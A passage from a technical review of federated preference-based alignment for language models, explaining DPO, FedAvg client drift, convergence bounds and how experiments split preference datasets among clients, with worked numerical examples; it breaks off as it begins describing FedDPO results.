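# Federated preference-based alignment: client drift, communication frequency and disagreement between users

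## Preference data that stays with its owners

Federated preference-based alignment trains a language model on human judgements without gathering them in one place. Alignment training normally starts from a central file of comparisons, in which people have read two answers to the same prompt and marked the one they prefer. In the federated version, each client, which may be a user, a device or an institution such as a hospital, keeps its own comparisons and trains its own copy of the model on them. A server averages the trained copies into one shared model and sends it back to the clients for another round of training.

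Averaging the copies only now and then saves communication, but between averagings each copy moves towards the answers its own client prefers. This is called client drift, and it moves the copies apart if the clients prefer different answers. Researchers have responded in three main ways. Some train one averaged model and try to limit the drift. Others combine the clients' preferences first and then train the language model, and a third group lets each client keep part of its model private.

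### Why the comparisons cannot be pooled

A preference comparison includes the user's prompt as well as their choice, and the prompt can concern their health, religion or family. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs*, regard both prompts and preferences as highly sensitive and expect most users to refuse to share them. They also write that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's Consumer Privacy Act forbid training on users' private data without explicit consent, but they cite no specific provision, so this is their own reading of the law. Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, adds the American health-privacy law HIPAA and gives the example of a hospital doctor who rates two treatment recommendations. The rating is useful for training, but the hospital may have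 no right to send it elsewhere.

Another motive for federated training, unrelated to law, is to learn from the people who use the system. Developers usually buy their comparisons from labellers or generate them with another model, and Wu and colleagues argue that labellers' tastes can differ from those of the eventual users. Some projects, such as OASST, collect comparisons centrally from real users, but federated training is meant to reach the users who would not hand theirs over.

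Keeping raw comparisons with their owners gives only limited protection, because the trained parameters are still shared and large models can memorise their training data. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) note this risk in *OpenFedLLM* and list differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to the updates, as one remedy.

### From a comparison to a training step

The unit of data is the preference pair: a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. To learn from such pairs one needs a rule that links the quality of two answers to the chance that a person picks one over the other. Nearly all work in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and sets

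P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 88 per cent.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a separate network, the reward model, on the comparisons to predict these scores. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

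Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, leaves out the reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference policy π_ref, and uses as an answer's score the amount by which training has raised that answer's probability above the reference. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model that produces the answers.) For one pair, the difference between the two scores is the margin

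m = β [ log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ],

where π_θ is the model in training, θ stands for its parameters, and β is a positive constant that controls how far the model departs from the reference. The loss for the pair is the negative log of the Bradley–Terry probability:

ℓ = −log σ(m).

Its gradient is

∇ℓ = −β σ(−m) v, with v = ∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x).

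The vector v is the direction in parameter space that raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A training step moves against the gradient, and so along v, and the factor βσ(−m) scales the step. Since σ(−m) is the probability the model assigns to the wrong ordering, the model changes most on pairs it ranks wrongly and barely changes on pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin. With β = 0.2, the value in Jiang's experiments, the factor is 0.1 at the start of training, when the model equals the reference and every margin is zero. It falls to about 0.01 at a margin of 3 and rises to 0.19 at a margin of −3.

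Jiang prints this gradient without the minus sign in both the derivation and the algorithm. The update as printed would train the model towards the rejected answers. The loss falls in the published experiments, so the code presumably uses the correct sign.

### One round of FedDPO

DPO is more practical than RLHF for federated training. RLHF trains in two stages and is prone to instability, and a failed run is hard to restart when the hardware belongs to many different parties. Ye and colleagues therefore chose DPO for OpenFedLLM and named the combination FedDPO. Each client runs DPO, and the server combines the results with federated averaging (FedAvg). Jiang writes the same algorithm for trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions; for a language model, the trajectory is the answer, token by token.

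Let N be the number of clients and n_i the number of preference pairs that client i holds. The server starts from a model that can already follow instructions, and every client uses a frozen copy of it as the reference policy in every round.

1. The server selects S of the N clients and sends them the current shared parameters θ. If S = N, participation is full; otherwise it is partial.
2. Each selected client draws a small batch of its own pairs, computes the margin of each pair against the frozen reference, averages the gradients over the batch and takes one step of size η. It does this E times without contacting anyone. E is the number of local steps.
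3. The client sends its new parameters θ_i to the server. The pairs stay where they are.
4. The server replaces the shared parameters by the weighted mean Σ λ_i θ_i, where λ_i is client i's share of all the pairs held by the clients in this round.

The server has the final model after R rounds. A client that takes part in every round has taken R × E steps and communicated R times, so raising E gives more training for the same number of messages. In their preference experiments, Ye and colleagues used N = 5 clients, S = 2 clients per round, E = 10 local steps and R = 100 rounds, so each client missed 60 of the 100 rounds on average.

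Sending a whole language model back and forth a hundred times would be slow, so most experiments train a LoRA ("low-rank adaptation") adapter instead. The original weight matrix W, with d rows and k columns, stays frozen, and training adjusts only an added product AB, where A has d rows and ρ columns, B has ρ rows and k columns, and the rank ρ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 8 leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. In OpenFedLLM, clients trained and sent only 4.2 million parameters for a model of 6.7 billion, or 0.06 per cent. At two bytes a number, each message is about 8 megabytes instead of 13 gigabytes. However, the server averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately, and the product of the two averages is generally not the average of the products.

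If L_i(θ) is the average DPO loss on client i's pairs, the shared objective is the weighted sum L(θ) = Σ λ_i L_i(θ) over all clients. The stationarity gap is ‖∇L(θ)‖², the squared length of the shared objective's gradient. When the gap is zero, no small change of the parameters lowers the shared loss to first order. Convergence theorems bound the number of rounds needed to bring the gap below some tolerance ε. The gap measures only the progress of the optimisation, so a small gap does not mean that the model gives good answers or that any particular client likes them.

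Gradient diversity measures how differently the clients' data pull on the same model. It is the mean squared distance between each client's gradient and the shared one,

(1/N) Σ ‖∇L_i(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖²,

and Jiang assumes that a single number, κ², bounds it for every possible θ. If all clients drew their pairs from the same distribution and had plenty of them, the diversity would be close to zero. The theory treats the random error that comes from using small batches separately, under the symbol ζ_g².

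### Four ways in which feedback can differ

Data are independent and identically distributed (IID) when every item comes from the same source by the same process. Preference data spread over clients are usually non-IID. This can have at least four different causes, though papers often treat it as one condition.

A programmer and a nurse ask a chatbot about different things, so their preference pairs produce different model updates even if each would endorse every choice the other made. A single model can in principle satisfy both, because the prompt indicates which kind of answer to give. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences may still suit individuals because preferences are "loosely partitioned by the prompts users ask".

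Clients hold different amounts of preference data. The usual average weights each client by its number of preference pairs, so a client with 100 pairs has twenty times the weight of a client with 5. The smaller client's gradient is also a poor estimate of its owner's general preferences, so two people with the same taste can look different by chance.

**Different noise.** People click carelessly, tire, or see no real difference between two answers. Some do so more than others.

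Two people can see the same prompt and the same two answers, think carefully, and still label the pair in opposite ways. This is the only case in which clients disagree about values, and the only one in which any single ranking must leave someone dissatisfied.

Noise in a client's labels weakens its expected DPO gradient, whereas firm disagreement reverses it. If a client's label on a pair is reversed with probability p, its expected gradient at the start of training is −(β/2)(1 − 2p)v. A careful client (p = 0) therefore pushes the model along v at full strength, a client who chooses at random (p = ½) has no effect on average, and a client who firmly prefers the other answer (p = 1) pushes at full strength in the opposite direction.

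Suppose half the clients have p = 0 and the other half p = 1 on one pair, with equal weights. At the start, their gradients cancel and the stationarity gap on that pair is zero, though each client's own gradient has length β‖v‖/2. Because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1, each gradient stays exactly β‖v‖/2 from the average at every margin m, so training does not bring them together. If two groups of clients differ only in their prompts, their gradients and the distance between them shrink as the model learns to rank both sets of pairs correctly. κ² does not distinguish these cases, so a high value can come from two professions with compatible wishes or from two factions with incompatible ones.

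In practice, disagreement between users is hard to tell apart from noise, because a single label does not show whether the same person would choose the same way again. To separate the two, an experimenter would need several clients to judge the same pairs, preferably more than once.

### How experiments divide the data

Research on federated preferences mostly takes a public dataset and deals it out to imaginary clients. What the experiment can show depends on the dealing. The main sources are these:

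| Dataset | Who chose the preferred answer | Division into clients |
|---|---|---|
| SHP: questions and answers from Reddit | Reddit users, by voting | 5 slices of 120 pairs (Jiang); 200 clients by topic (Wu and colleagues) |
| HH-RLHF: conversations with an AI assistant | Annotators judging helpfulness and harmlessness | 5 slices of 120 pairs (Jiang); 5 clients sharing 161,000 pairs (Ye and colleagues) |
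| UltraFeedback: instructions, each with four model answers | Numerical scores attached to the answers | 5 clients sharing 62,000 samples at random (Ye and colleagues) |
| TL;DR: summaries of Reddit posts | A team of labellers | 53 clients, one per labeller (Wu and colleagues) |

#### Slices of a pooled dataset

The simplest method splits one dataset into disjoint parts. Ye and colleagues split UltraFeedback at random and correctly describe the result as IID, because the clients differ only by chance. Jiang gave each of five clients 120 pairs from SHP or HH-RLHF and calls the partition non-IID, but gives no rule, such as a split by topic or annotator, that would make the parts differ systematically. If the parts came from a shuffled file, they differ only through sampling error, which is not negligible at 120 pairs but does not reflect differences between people. If they came from consecutive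 stretches of an unshuffled file, the prompts may differ as well.

Disjoint slices cannot contain opposite labels on the same pair, because no pair goes to two clients. A client built from SHP data also does not hold any individual's preferences, because the "preferred" answer in SHP is the one with the higher Reddit score, which combines the votes of many users.

#### Helpfulness against harmlessness

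HH-RLHF seems a natural source of conflict between clients because the preferred answers in one part help the user, while those in the other avoid harm, often by declining a request. An experimenter could give the helpfulness pairs to some clients and the harmlessness pairs to others. Neither of the HH-RLHF experiments in the table reports doing this. Ye and colleagues spread the dataset over five clients, and Jiang cut slices from it.

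Such a split would in any case mix differences in prompts with differences in preferences. Harmlessness data are full of dangerous requests and helpfulness data of ordinary ones, so most of the contrast would lie in the prompts, and a model can learn to refuse dangerous requests and answer ordinary ones. The preferences would conflict only on borderline requests, where helpfulness favours a full answer and harmlessness favours a refusal.

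#### Grouping by annotator or by topic

Wu and colleagues built two benchmarks that follow a stated rule. For TL;DR, they used the dataset's worker identifiers to make each of 53 labellers a client. This split is a poor test of personal disagreement because the labellers met from time to time to align their judgements, and Wu and colleagues conclude that preference heterogeneity is "not critical" in this task. The clients differ mostly in which posts they labelled, how much they labelled and how carefully they did it.

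For SHP, they divided questions from 18 subject areas among 200 clients using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter 0.3, which produces random shares that add up to one. A parameter well below 1 makes the shares very unequal, so a typical client holds questions from only a few areas. Clients therefore differ strongly in their prompts, to a degree that the parameter controls, and somewhat in how much data they hold. Voters on a cooking forum may also reward different qualities than voters on a legal one, but each question went to only one client, so the split creates no disagreements between clients about the same answer.

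#### Feedback from real users

In *FedLLM-Bench*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2024) aimed to replace artificial divisions of data among clients with natural ones. Their preference dataset, Fed-ChatbotPA, comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two chatbots and choose the better answer. Each visitor with at least 5 preference pairs became a client, which gave 747 clients and 9,508 pairs. Clients had an average of 13 pairs each, with a standard deviation of 21.

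These clients ask for different things, hold very unequal amounts of data, and vary in the measured quality of their data. They also differ in how often they chose the longer of two answers, although most chose it more than half the time. Ye, Ge and colleagues offer the spread in this last figure as evidence that individuals have different preferences, but the evidence is weak. Even if all 747 users were equally likely to choose the longer or the shorter answer, chance alone would make the observed share vary between users, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 at 13 pairs each and about 0.22 at 5 pairs. Users also saw different answers, and a longer answer can win because it is better. Differences in taste surely account for some of the spread, but it is impossible to tell from these data how much.

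The benchmark usually uses a batch size of 8 and 10 local steps for this kind of task, so a client with only 13 pairs passes through its whole dataset about six times in each round.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to capturing disagreement about values, though it was not made for federated learning. It contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening prompt, rated up to four answers on a sliding scale, and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. A third of the conversations were meant to be about something controversial in the participant's own community, and another third about something that reflected the participant's values. Every rating carries a pseudonymous identifier, so a researcher can treat each person as a client with about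 45 ratings and convert those ratings into preference pairs.

PRISM contains good evidence that people want different things from a model. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, with average ratings between 86 and 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed more about how much it matters that a model reflects their values. Those ratings averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26 and answers spread across the scale. Their prompts varied too. The researchers sorted 70 per cent of the opening prompts into 22 topics and found some links between a person's background and choice of topic, though a mixed group of participants wrote about each topic.

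Even so, PRISM does not isolate opposite labels. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two people almost never judged the same pair, and a difference between their ratings can reflect the topic, the answers available or the person. Kirk and colleagues also acknowledge that a sliding scale adds noise within each person's ratings and makes ratings harder to compare between people. Splitting PRISM into clients therefore mixes real disagreement with all the other kinds of heterogeneity.

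### Simulated clients and deployed systems

The clients in all the federated experiments described here are simulated. Jiang ran five clients on a single graphics processor, with a language model of 82 million parameters, and Wu and colleagues used machines with one processor each. *POPri* (2025), a paper on private federated learning with synthetic data, argues that even the 747 clients of FedLLM-Bench may be too few to imitate a production system. It also warns that older public datasets may already be in the training data of the language models under test.

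Real deployment would depend on who the clients are. In OpenFedLLM, Ye and colleagues consider training feasible for a handful of organisations with their own data centres, each with hardware at least as good as the consumer graphics card used in some of their experiments. Phones are harder to use because they have limited memory, lose connections and may be unavailable when the server selects them. Wu and colleagues still have phones in mind, and point out that small language models already run on them. These arguments and simulations don't show whether any company trains a product on federated preference data today.

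## How local training pulls clients apart

On its first local step, a client computes its gradient at the parameters the server has just sent out. From the second step on, it computes the gradient at its own parameters, which already differ from every other client's. *SCAFFOLD* (Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues, 2019) describes how each local model then moves towards its own client's optimum, so the average of the local models moves towards the mean of those optima. This mean usually differs from the parameters that minimise the shared objective.

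### Two clients on a line

The effect is easy to calculate in an invented example with two clients and a single parameter x. Client A has the loss ½x², which is lowest at 0. Client B has the loss 2(x − 1)², which is lowest at 1 and has four times the curvature. With equal weights, the slope of the shared loss is ½[x + 4(x − 1)], which is zero at x = 0.8. The shared optimum is closer to B's optimum because B's loss rises faster with distance.

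Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the server sends out 0.8, the optimum. The two slopes there are +0.8 and −0.8, so one step takes A to 0.72 and B to 0.88, and their average is still 0.8. On the second step A's slope is 0.72 but B's is only −0.48, because B's slope shrinks faster as B nears its minimum. A moves to 0.648 and B to 0.928, and the average falls to 0.788. After ten steps A is at 0.279 and B is at 0.999, so the round has moved the shared model from the optimum to 0.639.

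Over many rounds, FedAvg settles at the point where the moves of A and B over a whole round cancel. One step multiplies A's distance from 0 by 0.9 and B's distance from 1 by 0.6, so that point is

x = (1 − 0.6^E) / [(1 − 0.9^E) + (1 − 0.6^E)].

| Local steps E | FedAvg settles at | Shared loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.771 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 0.693 | 7% |
| 10 | 0.604 | 24% |
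| 20 | 0.532 | 45% |
| no limit | 0.500 | 56% |

With unlimited local steps, each client reaches its own optimum and the server averages 0 and 1. B's higher curvature put the shared optimum at 0.8, but it no longer affects the result because the endpoints don't depend on how steeply the losses rise around them.

Further rounds do not remove the error, since the model has stopped moving. A smaller step size reduces it but slows training. With steps of 0.01 and E = 10, FedAvg settles at 0.778, but each round removes only 22 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 82 per cent. Karimireddy and colleagues are referring to this slowdown when they write that drift forces FedAvg to use smaller steps. Drift-correction methods instead add a term to each client's gradient. According to *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), the ideal term is minus the client's own gradient at the shared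 optimum, which here means −0.8 for A and +0.8 for B.

Different optima alone do not cause the error. If B's loss were ½(x − 1)², with the same curvature as A's, the shared optimum would be 0.5 and FedAvg would settle there for every E, even though the two local models would still move apart in every round. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that clients can have very different gradients even when their second derivatives are identical.

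For small steps, the size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let g_i be the gradient of client i's loss at the shared optimum and H_i its matrix of second derivatives there. After e steps the client has moved by about −ηe g_i, so its gradient has become about g_i − ηe H_i g_i. Summed over E steps and averaged over the clients, the g_i cancel, because their mean is the shared gradient, which is zero. The H_i g_i need not cancel. FedAvg therefore settles at a distance from the optimum of about

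shift ≈ (η(E − 1)/2) · H̄⁻¹ · mean(H_i g_i),

where H̄ is the mean curvature. For the two parabolas this gives −0.024(E − 1), or 0.776 at E = 2, against the exact 0.771. If all clients have the same curvature H, the last factor is H times the mean gradient and so is zero.

The shift also vanishes if every g_i is zero, meaning that one set of parameters minimises every client's loss. Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, show that drift then does no lasting harm if the losses are convex. They expect this condition to hold in models with more parameters than the data require. A programmer and a nurse who ask different questions could meet it if the model is large enough to satisfy both.

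### Two clients and one pair of answers

The loss in preference training is logistic, not quadratic, and this changes what the average favours. In another invented example, two clients each choose many times between the same two answers to one prompt. Client A prefers answer 1 with probability 0.99 and client B with probability 0.40. The model's only parameter is the margin m of answer 1 over answer 2, and σ(m) is its predicted probability that answer 1 is preferred.

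A client who prefers answer 1 with probability p has the expected loss −p log σ(m) − (1 − p) log σ(−m), whose slope in m is σ(m) − p. Each client training alone would move the model until σ(m) = p. If the two clients are weighted equally, the slope of their average loss is zero when σ(m) equals the mean of their probabilities, 0.695.

The server, however, averages parameters, and the parameter is the log of the odds. A's fully trained margin is log(0.99/0.01) = 4.60 and B's is log(0.40/0.60) = −0.41. Their average is 2.09, and σ(2.09) is 0.89. A weighted mean of the two probabilities would equal 0.89 only if A had 83 per cent of the weight. A has this much influence because its preference is stronger, and log-odds grow without limit as a probability approaches 1. If A's probability were 0.999, the average of the trained models would be 0.96, while the shared optimum would rise only from 0.695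 to 0.6995.

Now suppose the clients prefer answer 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. Their fully trained margins are +2.20 and −2.20, which average to zero, so the model predicts 0.5, which is also the shared optimum. By symmetry, this holds for any number of local steps. FedAvg makes no error here, even though these clients disagree more than the original pair. Their gradient diversity at the shared optimum is 0.16, against 0.087 for the clients with 0.99 and 0.40. An experimenter who tests drift on two equal and opposite groups could therefore find none and wrongly conclude that disagreement is harmless.

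A large error also requires long local training. With steps of 0.1 and E = 10, FedAvg settles at about 0.696 for the 0.99 and 0.40 clients, almost exactly at the shared optimum. With E = 100 it settles at about 0.74. It approaches the limit of 0.89 only at much larger E, because A's loss is nearly flat around its minimum and A takes thousands of steps to reach it.

### The standard convergence bound

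Language models have too many parameters for calculations of this kind, so theorists bound the error instead. Suppose all N clients participate with equal weights and the shared loss starts at most Δ above its lowest possible value. L on its own, as opposed to the losses L(θ) and L_i(θ), denotes the smoothness constant, so moving the parameters by some distance changes any client's gradient by at most L times that distance. As before, ζ_g² is the variance of the error from small batches and κ² is the bound on gradient diversity.

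The proof tracks the average θ̄ of the clients' parameters after every local step, although the server computes this average only at the end of each round.

1. Each step moves θ̄ by −η times the mean of the clients' gradients. If each client computed its gradient at θ̄, this would be an ordinary training step on the shared objective. Instead each client computes it at its own θ_i, and smoothness limits the resulting squared error to L²V, where V = (1/N) Σ ‖θ_i − θ̄‖² is the spread of the local models. For η ≤ 1/L, the expected shared loss therefore changes in one step by at most

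 −(η/2)‖∇L(θ̄)‖² + (η/2)L²V + Lη²ζ_g²/(2N).

2. The spread V is zero at the start of a round. If gradients stayed constant, client i would after e steps be ηe times its gradient difference away from the average, which contributes at most η²e²κ² to V. Random errors contribute about η²eζ_g². Since e runs from 0 to E − 1, V averages at most c[η²E(E − 1)κ² + η²(E − 1)ζ_g²] over a round, with c a constant. Gradients do change along the way, but as long as ηEL is small this only makes c larger.

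3. Over all ER steps the shared loss cannot fall by more than Δ. Adding up the inequality from the first step and dividing by ηER/2 gives

 average stationarity gap ≤ 2Δ/(ηER) + Lηζ_g²/N + cL²η²(E − 1)ζ_g² + cL²η²E(E − 1)κ².

The term 2Δ/(ηER) is the remainder of the initial error, which shrinks with every additional step. The term Lηζ_g²/N is the batch noise left after averaging over N clients. The term with (E − 1)ζ_g² comes from noise that drives the local models apart even if all clients hold the same kind of data. The last term is client drift, which roughly quadruples when either E or the step size doubles.

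Koloskova and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind that also covers clients who average only with their neighbours. They simplify their rate by using E where the bound above has E − 1, but add that a sharper version removes the excess when all clients average after every step.

At E = 1 both drift terms are zero, however large κ² is. Each client computes its single gradient at the shared parameters, so the server's average is the same as one step on the pooled loss with N batches. Disagreement between clients makes their gradients differ, but the average is still an unbiased estimate of the shared gradient. The disagreement therefore doesn't harm the optimisation, though the shared objective may still not be worth minimising.

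The bound describes the worst case. Two parabolas with equal curvature have a positive κ² and no lasting error, and the mirrored clients have a larger κ² than the pair that FedAvg gets wrong. κ² therefore limits how much error drift can cause but does not measure how much it causes in a particular case.

### When only some clients take part

Partial participation adds a separate error because the clients in a given round do not represent all N. In the parabola example with E = 1, the server moves the model from 0.8 to 0.72 if it receives an update only from A, and to 0.88 if it receives one only from B. Neither client has drifted, since each took just one step from the shared parameters.

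In *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning*, Woodworth, Patel and Srebro (2020) estimate that picking S of the N clients at random without replacement adds about (1 − S/N)κ²/S to the variance of the gradient. The added variance is zero when all clients participate. For equal weights, the exact factor multiplying κ² is (N − S)/((N − 1)S). Ye and colleagues used two of five clients per round in their preference experiments, so sampling would have added up to 0.375κ² to the variance of the gradient in each round.

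Extra local steps do not reduce this variance. A client that averages a hundred gradients gives the server a good estimate of its own gradient but no information about the clients that were left out. Extra local steps do reduce the error from batch noise, which in the analysis of Karimireddy and colleagues is proportional to 1/√(rounds × local steps × participants).

The error from clients left out of a round is proportional to κ√((1 − S/N)/(RS)), so it does not depend on E. It falls as 1/√R, where R is the number of rounds, which is slower than the error from drift falls.

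### Why the drift-limited error falls slowly

The drift term contains no R, so more rounds reduce it only if the step size shrinks as well. Leave out the noise and write s = ηE for the total length of a client's local training in one round. For E well above 1, the bound then reduces, up to constants, to

Δ/(sR) + L²s²κ².

A larger s speeds up progress but also increases drift. The two terms balance when s³ is about Δ/(L²κ²R), which gives a bound of order (LΔκ/R)^(2/3). Eight times as many rounds therefore reduce the error by a factor of four. Without drift, s could stay fixed at about 1/L and the error would fall in proportion to 1/R, so eight times as many rounds would reduce it by a factor of eight. The bound does not depend on the number of local steps, because a client that takes twice as many steps must halve the length of each.

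Batch noise can hide this effect. When noise dominates, the best attainable error is of order √(LΔζ_g²/(NER)), which falls more slowly with R than the drift error does. Drift is the larger problem until R reaches about LΔκ⁴(NE)³/ζ_g⁶, where the two errors are equal. More local steps average out more noise, so drift limits progress for longer. Koloskova and colleagues similarly conclude that the number of local steps and the differences between clients matter little when gradients are very noisy, and much more when large batches make gradients precise.

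For convex losses, Woodworth and colleagues partly answer whether a better proof could remove the slow term. For any number of clients, local steps and rounds, they construct losses in four dimensions on which local training with a fixed step size has an error of at least order 1/R, unless the clients' gradients at the optimum are very similar. Error here means the height of the loss above its minimum, not the stationarity gap. More local steps do not reduce this lower bound. Since 1/R falls faster than R^(−2/3), the bound does not rule out a better rate than the one derived above. For non-convex losses, which include those of language models, Karimireddy and colleagues prove an upper bound whose drift term is of order R^(−2/3) but list no matching lower bound.

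Karimireddy and colleagues also prove a lower bound for strongly convex losses, using a construction close to the parabola example. One client has the loss μx² + Gx and the other −Gx, so the shared loss is ½μx², with its optimum at 0. If both clients start at the optimum, their slopes cancel on the first local step. The first client's slope then changes as it moves while the second's stays constant, so they no longer cancel from the second step on. Even with exact gradients and full participation, the error after R rounds is at least of order G²/(μR²), provided the starting error is larger than that. Ordinary training with one averaged step per round would reduce the error exponentially.

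Both lower bounds apply to plain averaging, as in FedDPO, but not to methods in which the server can multiply the averaged update by a large factor while clients take very short steps. In the extreme, the local models hardly move, and the method becomes minibatch training, in which every client computes all its gradients at the shared parameters and the server takes one step.

Woodworth and colleagues compared minibatch training with local training on a task that uses the same logistic loss as DPO. They used 25 machines to train a linear classifier to tell even from odd handwritten digits. Each machine had its own pair of one even and one odd digit, and they varied the share of its data that came from this pair instead of a common mixture. They tuned the step size separately for each setting. Local training did worse than minibatch training unless the machines' data were very similar and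 the number of local steps was large, while the differences between machines hardly affected minibatch training. The same labelling rule applied on every machine, so the machines differed only in the images they held, much as clients may differ only in their prompts.

### What DPO's loss changes

Two papers claim that preference training makes drift worse. Jiang writes that local updates amplify the drift of DPO gradients in ways that the standard analysis of federated training misses. Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, attribute an "increased sensitivity to client heterogeneity" to the form of the DPO gradient, in which a sigmoid weight multiplies the difference between two log-probability gradients. (Their formula prints σ(m) for this weight, but their description of it fits only σ(−m).)

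The claim can be checked in a simple case, with calculations that come from neither paper. Jiang assumes a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(θᵀφ) for a fixed list of features φ. Suppose such a policy chooses a whole answer at once. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to one is then the same for both answers and cancels from the margin, which becomes a linear function of θ:

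m = β θᵀ(φ⁺ − φ⁻) − constant.

DPO is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. The loss is convex, its smoothness constant is at most β²‖φ⁺ − φ⁻‖²/4, and the standard analysis applies unchanged.

This loss is milder than a quadratic one in that a single pair's gradient is never longer than β‖v‖, however wrong the model is, so a finite κ² exists whenever the features are bounded. No such κ² exists for the two parabolas, because the difference between their slopes, 4 − 3x, grows without limit as |x| increases. A step of size η on one pair changes that pair's margin by ηβ²σ(−m)‖v‖², so halving β at the same learning rate cuts this change to a quarter or less at the start of training.

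#### Opposite labels and different prompts

If two clients label the same pair in opposite ways, their losses are −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), which differ by exactly m. Since m is linear in θ, both losses have the same second derivatives everywhere, β²σ(m)σ(−m)(φ⁺ − φ⁻)(φ⁺ − φ⁻)ᵀ, as does the loss for any mixture of the two labels. The clients' gradients point in opposite directions, but their curvature is equal, so the shift of order η(E − 1) calculated above is zero.

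The remaining shift is of order η²E² and arises because the curvature changes as the margin grows. This shift is why the clients with probabilities 0.99 and 0.40 ended up at 0.696 instead of 0.695 after rounds of ten steps. For the mirrored clients, it is zero.

Clients with different prompts do not have this protection, because their feature differences vary, and so do the curvatures of their losses. Suppose θ is a single number that sets how much the model favours longer answers, and the margin is θ times the difference in length. Client A's prompts draw short answers that differ in length by 1 unit, and A chooses the longer one 90 per cent of the time. Client B's prompts draw long answers that differ by 3 units, and B chooses the longer one 30 per cent of the time. Near θ = 0, B's loss has about nine times the curvature of A's.

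The shared optimum is θ = −0.08, a slight preference for shorter answers. With ten local steps of 0.1, FedAvg settles at about +0.09, a slight preference for longer ones. B's model comes close to its own optimum within the round and slows down, while A's keeps moving at nearly its initial speed. The shift is already present at first order in η because the clients' gradients conflict at the shared optimum and their curvatures differ. The invented lengths affect the size of this shift but not its cause.

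Dividing questions among clients by topic, as Wu and colleagues did with SHP, can produce more drift than having users label the same pairs in opposite ways. Strong drift in an experiment is therefore not evidence that the clients hold conflicting values.

#### Labels without noise

The comparison changes when clients train for a long time between averagings. For a client who always chooses answer 1, the loss −log σ(m) keeps falling as the margin m grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. With gradient descent from zero at a learning rate of 0.1, the margin reaches about 0.45 after 10 steps, 2.2 after 100 and 4.6 after 1,000. The reference policy does not stop this growth, because DPO uses it only as the point from which to measure the margin.

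Preference datasets usually contain one label for each pair, so almost every label appears certain in a client's data. If the model has enough parameters to fit each pair separately, the client's local optimum is at infinity, even if its user's preferences are weak.

In one example, four equally weighted clients judge the same pair of answers. Three always choose answer 1 and one always chooses answer 2, so the shared optimum is a predicted probability of 0.75 that answer 1 is better. With a step size of 0.1, FedAvg settles at about 0.75 for E = 10, 0.81 for E = 100 and 0.92 for E = 1,000. As E grows without bound, the prediction approaches 1, because each client's margin for its preferred answer grows at the same slow rate and three of the four clients prefer answer 1.

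#### Neural networks

A language model is not log-linear, and this weakens the protection for opposite labels. Let D be the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers, so that v is its gradient and ∇²D its matrix of second derivatives. The curvature of −log σ(m) is

β²σ(m)σ(−m)vvᵀ − βσ(−m)∇²D,

and for the opposite label the second part becomes +βσ(m)∇²D. The two clients' curvatures therefore differ by β∇²D at every margin. If D is linear in θ this is zero, but in a neural network it generally is not. Nor is it zero for a LoRA adapter, whose two trainable matrices multiply each other, or for a log-linear policy that writes its answer token by token.

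As a result, even two equal and opposite groups can shift the shared model at first order. At m = 0, where their gradients cancel, a round of E steps moves the shared model by about η²E(E − 1)(β²/8)∇²D v. The factor β²/8 is only 0.005 when β = 0.2, but ∇²D and v can be large in a model with billions of parameters. None of the papers discussed here measures them.

Jiang is therefore right that preference gradients are nonlinear and that local steps can magnify differences between clients, but neither property is specific to DPO. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce given answers, the cross-entropy loss also weights its gradient by the remaining error and also has no finite minimum when each prompt has a single correct answer. To show that the contrast between two answers adds drift of its own, an experimenter would have to train the same clients once on the preferred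 answers alone and once on the pairs, with step sizes chosen so that the local models move equally far in both cases. The experimenter would then compare how far each averaged model ends up from its own shared optimum.

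## The case for one averaged model

Researchers who train a single averaged model expect clients to agree on most of what makes an answer good. In *OpenFedLLM*, Ye and colleagues describe clients' views of helpfulness as "likely largely-overlapped", though each client may also hold values particular to its culture. If that is right, it makes sense to learn the shared views from everyone's data, because few clients have enough preference pairs to learn them alone. Client drift is then an optimisation error that a better algorithm can reduce without changing the shared objective.

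### Pooling against training alone

Ye and colleagues tested FedDPO in 2024, starting from an "uncensored" model of 7 billion parameters that could follow instructions but had no preference training. They trained LoRA adapters of rank 8 with batches of 32 pairs. As described earlier, training ran for 100 rounds, with two of the five clients taking ten local steps in each round. For comparison, they trained the model on one client's pairs alone.

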